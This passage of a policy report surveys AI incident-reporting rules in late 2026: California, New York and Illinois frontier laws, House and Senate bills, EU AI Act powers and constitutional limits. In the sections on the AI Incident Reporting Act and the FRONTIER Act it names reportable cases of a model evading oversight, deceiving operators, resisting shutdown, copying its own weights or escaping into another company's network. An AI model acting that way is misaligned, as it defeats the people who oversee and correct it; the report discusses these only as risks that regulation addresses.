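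On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). But the governor cannot change SB 53's definition of an incident by order, and the act lets Cal OES make regulations only on recognizing federal reporting standards.

Nobody outside the state government seems to know how many incident reports California has received. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and even legislators' copies may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). The State of California's official register, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first summary of these reports as due on January 1, 2027, and shows none filed so far. The summary will combine incidents and leave out companies' names.

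There has been little visible enforcement. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*), and the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies mainly on older laws.

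### How state reports could reach federal agencies

Cal OES and California's Attorney General may send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Illinois has a similar rule for incident reports. Neither law mentions sending the summaries of internal use to federal agencies, and both allow only staff with a specific need to know to see them. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing because they think assessments of internal use may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security.

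The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state share both kinds of report with other government bodies. From 2027, New York may therefore be the most useful of the three states to federal officials. But the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a model used only by staff in San Francisco might fall outside it.

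None of the laws names a federal recipient or sets a deadline for forwarding a report. California's reports go to its Cybersecurity Integration Center, which also works with a network that states use to share information about cyber threats, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The network might help spread technical details of an attack, but it is poorly suited to sharing a developer's trade secrets.

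The receiving offices may also struggle to assess the reports they receive. The laws do not provide for security clearances, and federal officials cannot share related classified intelligence with state staff who lack them. Some people at the California and Illinois agencies may already have clearances because of their homeland security work, but New York's office is part of a department that regulates banks and insurers. None of the states receives a copy of the model to test.

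New York and Illinois can charge large developers for the cost of running the system, which should help them hire specialists. California has hired at least one. A contributor to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, now works at Cal OES.

All three laws let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has recognised as roughly equivalent or stricter. Reports could then go directly to the federal government, although New York would still require copies. Illinois would accept only a federal standard that included independent audits. A developer that chooses this option and then fails to follow the federal standard violates state law. A state could therefore enforce the reporting system that the president's Super Intelligence Force is planning, without an act of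 Congress, if it recognised that system as strict enough.

### Arguments over state regimes

Supporters argue that the states have passed laws while Congress has not, and Pritzker said when he signed the Illinois law that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald. *Trust but Verify* argues that governments risk locking in bad policies if they regulate too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. State reporting can give governments evidence for better decisions, though the report also urges California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

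Opponents of state AI laws warn of a patchwork of conflicting rules. States have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150 of them, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The Center for American Entrepreneurship calls for clear national standards instead in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*.

The objection is weaker for the three frontier laws than for state AI laws in general. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a published framework designed to satisfy all three states. A developer could also meet every ordinary incident deadline by reporting to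 each state within 72 hours. But the rules could diverge. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

National security is a stronger objection. A state office can do little about a foreign attempt to steal a model, and each office that holds sensitive reports is another target for spies. Arnold and Llerena agree that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle such matters. They conclude that states should share more of what they collect with the federal government rather than stop collecting it.

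### Federal attempts to override the laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had such laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026).

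A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. A conflict with federal statute would be hard to show, because none sets general reporting rules for frontier developers. The department could also argue that the state laws burden interstate commerce too heavily, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). That case concerned California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, and most of the affected farms were in other states. The three AI laws apply equally to local and out-of-state developers, which would help the states defend them.

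Federal agencies may have an easier way to limit SB 53. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. The Pentagon might therefore be able to use a confidentiality clause to keep California from getting information about a military model.

No court appears to have blocked any of the three laws by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the Justice Department has challenged them. Congress could displace them by statute, as some federal proposals would.

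## Proposals in Congress for federal reporting duties

No federal statute requires frontier developers as a class to report to the government, but members of both parties proposed several bills in 2026 that would. The two most detailed reporting bills are in the House, and both would require reports to the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act relies on compute thresholds and licensed inspectors and would preempt state reporting laws. The AI Incident Reporting Act relies mainly on models' capabilities and has no preemption clause.

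### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. The bill contains one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they had released in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds duties to the one before:

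- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It would have to report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model it releases.
- A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It would have to register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and send quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use.
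- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by Commerce, to assess it continuously.

Anthropic's revenue and spending would almost certainly put it in the top tier.

Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Much of this comes from the state laws, but the bill defines an incident more broadly. The theft of a model's weights or any loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt.

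An incident report would include the date, the reason the event qualified and whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary could require more details by regulation.

The verification organisations would have access to a very large developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, they would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. They would judge both whether the developer had followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce.

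The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time and read the verifier's supporting material. But the bill doesn't give officials their own power to subpoena documents, enter a laboratory or test a model. It is unclear whether officials would see the full annual audit reports, because one clause gives them only a redacted report, while another seems to entitle them to an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions.

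The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. No other official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on this ground. The bill might prevent a repeat of the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic, if the government's concern was the model's danger rather than who could get it.

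### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June. It includes no safety frameworks, audits or emergency orders, but its reports could reveal more about unreleased models. Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers to cover, based on "capability or other thresholds". A developer would then have seven days to report any of the following:

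- a model's apparent attempt to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to other systems;
- the theft of model weights, a credible attempt to steal them, or a model's own attempt to copy them out;
- a model's ability to give serious help with cyberattacks on important systems or with biological, chemical, nuclear or similar weapons;
- evidence that a model, unprompted, can greatly speed up or automate AI research, if the developer sees serious implications for security or public safety;
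- a near miss, in which one of these was likely to cause serious harm and only luck or an outsider prevented it.

Several of these duties depend on what a model can do, whether or not it has done any harm. If a developer found in testing that an internal model could break into power companies, it would have to tell Commerce within a week, even if it never planned to release the model. If the law had been in force in early 2026, it would probably have covered the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview.

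Each report would have to include the date the developer discovered the problem. Officials could then judge whether the company had delayed reporting it, which outsiders could not do for most of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026. Commerce could also inspect records, issue subpoenas and take sworn testimony to check compliance.

In return, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, and no government could use it to regulate or punish the developer. Officials could still act on a report to prevent harm or to enforce the reporting duty. A state could also sue over the underlying incident if it had independent evidence, such as the victim's logs.

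| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; larger companies have more duties | Developers of models that Commerce designates, mainly by capability |
| What they report | Incidents, risks of internal use, safety frameworks and assessments of released models | Incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities |
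| Deadline | 72 hours for incidents; every three months for internal use, unless officials agree to another schedule | Seven days, or less if serious harm is imminent or under way |
| Who receives the reports | The Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in | The Secretary of Commerce, who informs ten congressional leaders and committee chairs |
| Follow-up | Extra assessments by licensed verifiers, for very large developers | Subpoenas, inspection of records and sworn testimony |
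| Confidentiality | Incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential; frameworks and audits public, with redactions | All reports confidential |
| Maximum penalty for reporting failures | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million per violation per day |
| State law | Displaces state rules on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports | No preemption clause |

The state laws might not require a developer to report the escape described earlier, in which staff discovered at 9 am on a Monday that a model had entered another company's network. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on an internet forum, the FRONTIER Act's "loss of control" clause covers any such escape. Under that interpretation, the developer would have to report by 9 am on Thursday if the model used more than 10^26 operations. Under Moran's bill, it would have until the following Monday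 if Commerce had designated the model.

Neither bill requires the advance notice of training runs that BIS proposed in 2024. Developers registering under the FRONTIER Act would tell officials who owns them and whom to contact, but not what they plan to train.

### Proposals in the Senate

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in July. The bill would require companies to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. It covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

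The law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* calls the proposal "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The NSA would share its security advice, but the company could ignore it and release the model anyway. A company that withheld a model from the NSA would have seven days after a warning to withdraw it from the market and give the agency access. After that, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, and a court could impose more. Anthropic earned about $180 million a day in the third quarter.

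The deadline depends on a release, so a model that stayed inside the company would never reach the NSA under this rule. The bill would also create a public database of AI incidents, with the victims' names removed, but companies would report to it voluntarily.

On September 24, Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican Senators Katie Britt and James Lankford presented a transparency bill. It would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The FTC can already question individual companies, but this bill would create a standing duty to disclose.

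The choice of enforcer may be contentious. In the spring, former FTC chief technologist Neil Chilson warned that companies might distrust the agency's approach to rulemaking, especially while critics accuse it of becoming political. He was discussing an earlier transparency bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. The industry group TechNet told the same outlet that it supports federal transparency rules.

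Warner also tried to pass a mandatory-review bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent on September 29. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. A single objection defeats a unanimous consent request, so the failure does not show how a full vote would have gone.

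An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test the most powerful models. Companies that refused to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a six-principle framework on October 7. It calls for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026). Continuous testing could reveal changes that Warner's single check before release would miss, but the framework is an outline, not a bill. The same day, a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House,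 Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. More lawsuits could also expose more internal documents.

### Two drafts from outside Congress

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough".

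The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require evaluators to have a licence, which could keep out incompetent ones but would also let officials exclude those they disliked. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce act before going to court, and most court review would come only after a final order. Requiring the Secretary to go to court first would protect a company from an arbitrary order, but a dangerous model might stay in use while a judge considered the evidence.

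In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation released a narrower proposal that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Under the House bills, officials would get some of this information only if a developer identified a catastrophic risk or found that a model could greatly accelerate research. Regular disclosure might reveal a gradual shift from human to AI researchers much earlier. But it could also help competitors judge how fast a company was moving, a risk Charnock and colleagues raised about similar reports.

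### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act already lets officials question developers and test their models. Under Article 91, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined.

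Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the answers are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The office can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026, although providers of models on the European market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying rules. A July 2026 amendment postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI systems but not these powers.

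Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. At the FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day, penalties for a single violation would take more than five years to reach that sum.

American developers have to answer the European Commission because they sell their models in Europe. But the EU AI Act would mostly not cover a model used only inside an American laboratory, and the Commission does not have to share what it learns with the US government.

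### Compute or capability

A compute threshold is easy to apply before training, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below 10^26 operations. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act if it had trained one larger model, but it would not have to report an escape by a smaller one. The Under Secretary could only raise the threshold, so Congress would have to pass a law to lower it.

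The FRONTIER Act's revenue tests leave a different gap. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on a model, used it only internally and sold nothing would have to report incidents, but its low revenue would exempt it from publishing a safety framework and sending quarterly reports on internal use.

Capability triggers, like those in Moran's and Warner's bills, could cover a small but dangerous model. But they take effect only after training, and developers and officials have to agree on what counts as dangerous. Companies might also test less if a bad result creates a duty to report.

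The EU uses both training compute and capabilities to identify models that pose systemic risks. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risks, and the Commission can add models trained with less compute if they have similar capabilities.

### Public or private reports

Public reports let researchers, journalists and customers check a company's statements, and make it harder for officials to ignore a warning. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models could do.

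Developers can argue that making details public would help attackers, competitors and plaintiffs. Of the proposals, Moran's bill protects developers most. Under it, an official who learned from a report that a company had been careless could warn the victims but could not use the report to punish the company.

The FRONTIER Act would make general documents public and keep incident reports confidential. Congress would receive an annual summary that omits companies' names. The bill exempts verifiers' reports from public-records requests but does not expressly exempt incident reports, so these could probably be withheld only under the general exemptions for trade secrets and confidential business information.

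### Self-reports or inspection

Self-reporting costs little, and the developer usually knows its models best. But a company can report only what it has noticed. An outside inspector could check whether the company's monitoring would catch an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in its letter that audits must be mandatory and independent.

Some in the industry object to the cost and to sharing sensitive data. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic of the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

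Verifiers may also be reluctant to criticise the companies that hire them. The FRONTIER Act would require conflict-of-interest rules, and Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether the verifiers remained independent. But verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. This might attract more firms while giving them less reason to be careful.

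Government inspectors would not depend on a developer for business, but they would need expertise that is scarce at the Commerce Department. They could also use their access for political ends.

### One federal rule or a floor

Companies would prefer to follow one set of rules, and a federal office could combine their reports with classified intelligence more easily than a state could. The September letter instead asked Congress to set a minimum and let states add to it, because the signatories feared that Congress would replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Preemption also has opponents on the right, including Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

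The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no end date. It bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks. Lawyers could dispute whether "new" covers laws states have already passed, such as California's SB 53.

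If it does, developers might temporarily not have to report incidents under either the state or the federal system. The clause would presumably take effect at once, while Commerce would have 180 days to set up the federal incident system and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. States also could not require incident reports about models below the federal threshold.

The bill would preserve general state laws, including the consumer protection law behind California's suit against OpenAI. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal incident reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

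### Prospects in the lame-duck session

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and there is no clear sign that either chamber had passed one.

| Proposal | Stage |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in the House in July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in the House in June |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | In the Senate Commerce Committee since July 21 |
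| Transparency bill enforced by the FTC | Presented in the Senate on September 24 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Blocked in the Senate on September 29 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill (S. 2938) | In the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025 |
| Cantwell's framework | An outline |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced; the company promised revisions |
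| Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal | A policy proposal |

Separate talks on a bipartisan Senate bill had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The negotiators' draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Cruz, who objected to Warner's bill, chairs the Commerce Committee, where two of the other Senate bills are pending.

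These bills, like the DPA Modernization Act, will expire with the current Congress if they have not passed by early January. The lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress lasts only a few weeks, which leaves little time for hearings and separate votes. If any of them passes, it will most likely be as part of the planned package combining the annual defence bill and a stopgap funding bill, but nothing public suggests that the package includes any of these reporting duties.

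The pilot programme in Warner's July bill for sharing intelligence about foreign threats with AI developers may have a better chance of becoming law. It closely resembles one in the Senate's intelligence authorization bill, which Congress often attaches to the defence bill. But the programme would not require developers to report on their own models.

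## Constitutional limits on making AI companies report

A clear statute would answer the objection, raised under the major questions doctrine, that Congress has not given officials the authority to require reporting. A developer could still argue that the statute violates the Constitution. The First Amendment limits laws that make people speak, the Fourth limits searches, and the Fifth requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The same limits apply to state laws. None of them rules out compulsory reporting, but a badly drafted law could fail under any of them.

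### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak. When a law makes someone convey a particular message, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass. Courts are more lenient about commercial speech, which at its core means speech that proposes a transaction, such as advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe two easier tests for it:

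- Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980), asks whether the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test (1985) allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass.

Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could make him mention the costs. Some judges would limit the Zauderer test to misleading advertising, but courts have also applied it to cigarette warnings and to labels showing where meat comes from.

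The Supreme Court limited the *Zauderer* test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The court refused to apply the test because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. It said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

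Lower courts have since disagreed about what counts as controversial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones. But Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have rejected cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts disagree at least as much about catastrophic risks from AI.

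Developers would probably rely most on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a case about social media. California required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation, and what they did about such posts. Judge Smith (2024) wrote for the Ninth Circuit that these reports were not commercial speech, even though a company had to report only its existing policies, because they would reveal its opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement probably failed because California could have informed consumers in less intrusive ways. It did not decide whether the state could make platforms disclose their terms of service and enforcement methods without reference to those categories.

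A developer could argue that a safety statute works in the same way, because the legislature defines "catastrophic risk" and the company must give its views on a disputed subject in the state's terms. The best reply is that the platforms had to take positions on other people's lawful speech, whereas a developer would be describing its own technology. Whether a model can hack a power company, for example, is a technical question, even if politicians argue about the answer.

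### Confidential reports, facts and opinions

Requiring a report that only officials read does not force a company to spread a message to the public. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington applied a lenient test to information that investment managers had to give the SEC. The court considered only the disclosures to the agency, not the later publication of that information.

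A reporting requirement can raise First Amendment problems even if the reports are confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services could harm children. The court rejected the state's argument that the First Amendment did not apply to confidential reports. It applied strict scrutiny because the law made businesses give opinions about harmful content and, in effect, act as censors for the state.

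A year later, in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, Judge Koh (2025) tried to separate such cases from routine reporting. Oregon required drug companies to tell a state agency about their costs, profits and reasons for large price rises, and the agency published most of the answers. Koh thought courts should reserve strict scrutiny for reporting rules that demand political or ideological statements. Otherwise, she warned, thousands of ordinary reporting rules could be in doubt. She did not have to settle the point, because the majority found that Oregon's law regulated commercial speech and survived intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting in part, thought that making companies explain their pricing went beyond commercial speech.

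A risk assessment usually mixes facts, such as the number of operations in a training run or a model's success in 14 of 20 simulated attacks, with opinions, such as a conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. An estimate that safeguards would stop 95% of attackers falls between the two, because it is a technical judgement that later evidence could disprove.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements and to avoid imposing the government's view of contested issues. But an engineer's opinion about whether a safeguard will work may be more useful to officials than a table of scores. A legislature could require the facts in one clause and the company's interpretation in another, so that the first could survive if a court struck down the second.

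The drug companies' association, PhRMA (2026), has asked the Supreme Court to review the Oregon decision in a case now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. PhRMA argues in its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) that governments already cite the decision to justify disclosure rules in "emerging industries". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), writing about the case, argues that compulsory disclosure is compelled speech and can also violate the Fifth Amendment when it exposes trade secrets. If the Supreme Court hears the case, its ruling could change the law on compelled speech and trade secrets.

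### xAI's challenge to California

The main First Amendment case about AI disclosure concerns California's Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material.

Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law in December 2025, just before the law took effect. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that the law compelled speech and was too vague.

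On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare AI models. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* test, which is easier for the government to meet. He also thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once both sides had produced more evidence.

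The trade secrets claim did worse. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified its own secrets precisely enough. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries. Their compliance makes it harder to argue that any summary would ruin a developer, though xAI's data may be more distinctive.

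xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California replied that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, so the law remains in force.

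Legal experts told Transformer that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger other transparency laws (*The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*). Even a ruling for California might do little to support requiring public reports on models that a company keeps for its own use, because Bernal's reasoning depends on customers choosing between products, and outsiders can't buy those models. A legislature that wanted such reports would need another justification, such as public safety.

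### Document demands and inspections

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes, but agencies can easily satisfy it when they demand documents. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the FTC had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices and then demanded reports showing that they had obeyed. The Supreme Court upheld the demand. An agency may require information without suspecting a violation, as long as the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

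But the company must have a chance to object before it faces a penalty. A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down this requirement because owners could not first ask a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, to review the demand. The city could have given owners that chance by using a subpoena that the hotel could challenge.

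Opponents of a standing reporting duty could cite a 2019 case in which a federal judge in New York blocked a city law requiring Airbnb to hand over data about its hosts every month. The law covered a huge number of records, whether or not officials suspected wrongdoing. But a quarterly report on a few training runs would be far smaller and would concern the company's own activities. The Supreme Court also upheld banks' standing duty to report large cash transactions in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). A statute that let a developer challenge a question before fines began would meet most of the remaining objection.

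Entering a company's premises is harder to justify than requesting documents. Inspectors normally need the owner's consent or a warrant, as the Supreme Court held for workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). They can get a warrant without evidence of a violation by showing a judge that they chose the site under a neutral plan, such as one that covers every large developer once a year. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspection can still be unannounced.

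Closely regulated industries are an exception, but the Supreme Court noted in *Patel* that it had recognised only four in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Even in these industries, *New York v. Burger* (1987) requires that the government have a substantial interest, that inspections without a warrant be necessary, and that the law limit when, where and what officials may inspect.

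Supporters of AI inspections could point out that in *Patel* the Supreme Court distinguished hotels from businesses that pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". A laboratory testing a model that can attack hospitals arguably poses such a risk. But general business rules do not make an industry closely regulated, and the first state laws aimed at frontier developers are less than a year old. The government would also struggle to explain why it could not get a warrant, since it can do so without alerting the company. In an emergency, such as an attack in progress by an escaped model, officials could probably enter without one.

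### Trade secrets as property

The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Pesticide companies had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data before they could sell their products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property if state law protects them as such. Whether disclosure amounted to a taking depended on what the law said when Monsanto submitted its data:

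| Period | What the law said | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | Nothing about disclosure | No, because Monsanto had no promise of secrecy |
| 1972 to 1978 | The agency could not disclose data marked as trade secrets | Yes, because disclosure would break an explicit promise |
| After 1978 | The agency could publish health, safety and environmental data | No, because Monsanto knew the terms when it applied |

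A promise of confidentiality makes a reporting duty easier to defend, because a company that tells officials a secret in confidence still has the secret. But if officials later publish the secret, the promise strengthens the company's claim for compensation. A legislature that wants to publish some of the data should say so before companies submit it.

AI developers could argue that, unlike pesticide makers, they do not need the government's permission to sell their products and so get nothing in exchange for their secrets. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government could not take part of a farmer's raisin crop in exchange for letting him sell the rest. In 2002, a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients. A developer that only uses a model internally has a stronger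 argument, because it is not asking for access to any market.

States can cite the Oregon case in partial reply. Oregon's agency could publish a drug company's trade secrets if the public interest required it. Koh's majority refused to strike down this power before it was used, partly because publishing some of the data might leave the rest valuable. The agency had never used the power, although companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023, according to PhRMA. But Koh also relied on the drug industry's long history of regulation, and frontier AI has no comparable history.

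Even if a developer could show a taking, the usual remedy would be money. Under *Monsanto*, an owner who can sue the federal government for compensation generally cannot get a court order to stop the disclosure. An award could still be very large if officials published a method worth billions of dollars.

### Three model duties

Suppose a statute required frontier developers to send a confidential quarterly report on their training runs, publish a safety framework, and admit inspectors who arrive unannounced and without a warrant.

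| Duty | Compelled speech | Searches | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly confidential report | Low risk if it asks for facts | Low risk if companies can seek review before a penalty | Low risk while officials keep it confidential |
| Public safety framework | Moderate risk | Low risk | Low risk if companies can redact secrets |
| Unannounced inspection | Low risk | High risk without a warrant | Low risk if officials only look; higher if they take copies |

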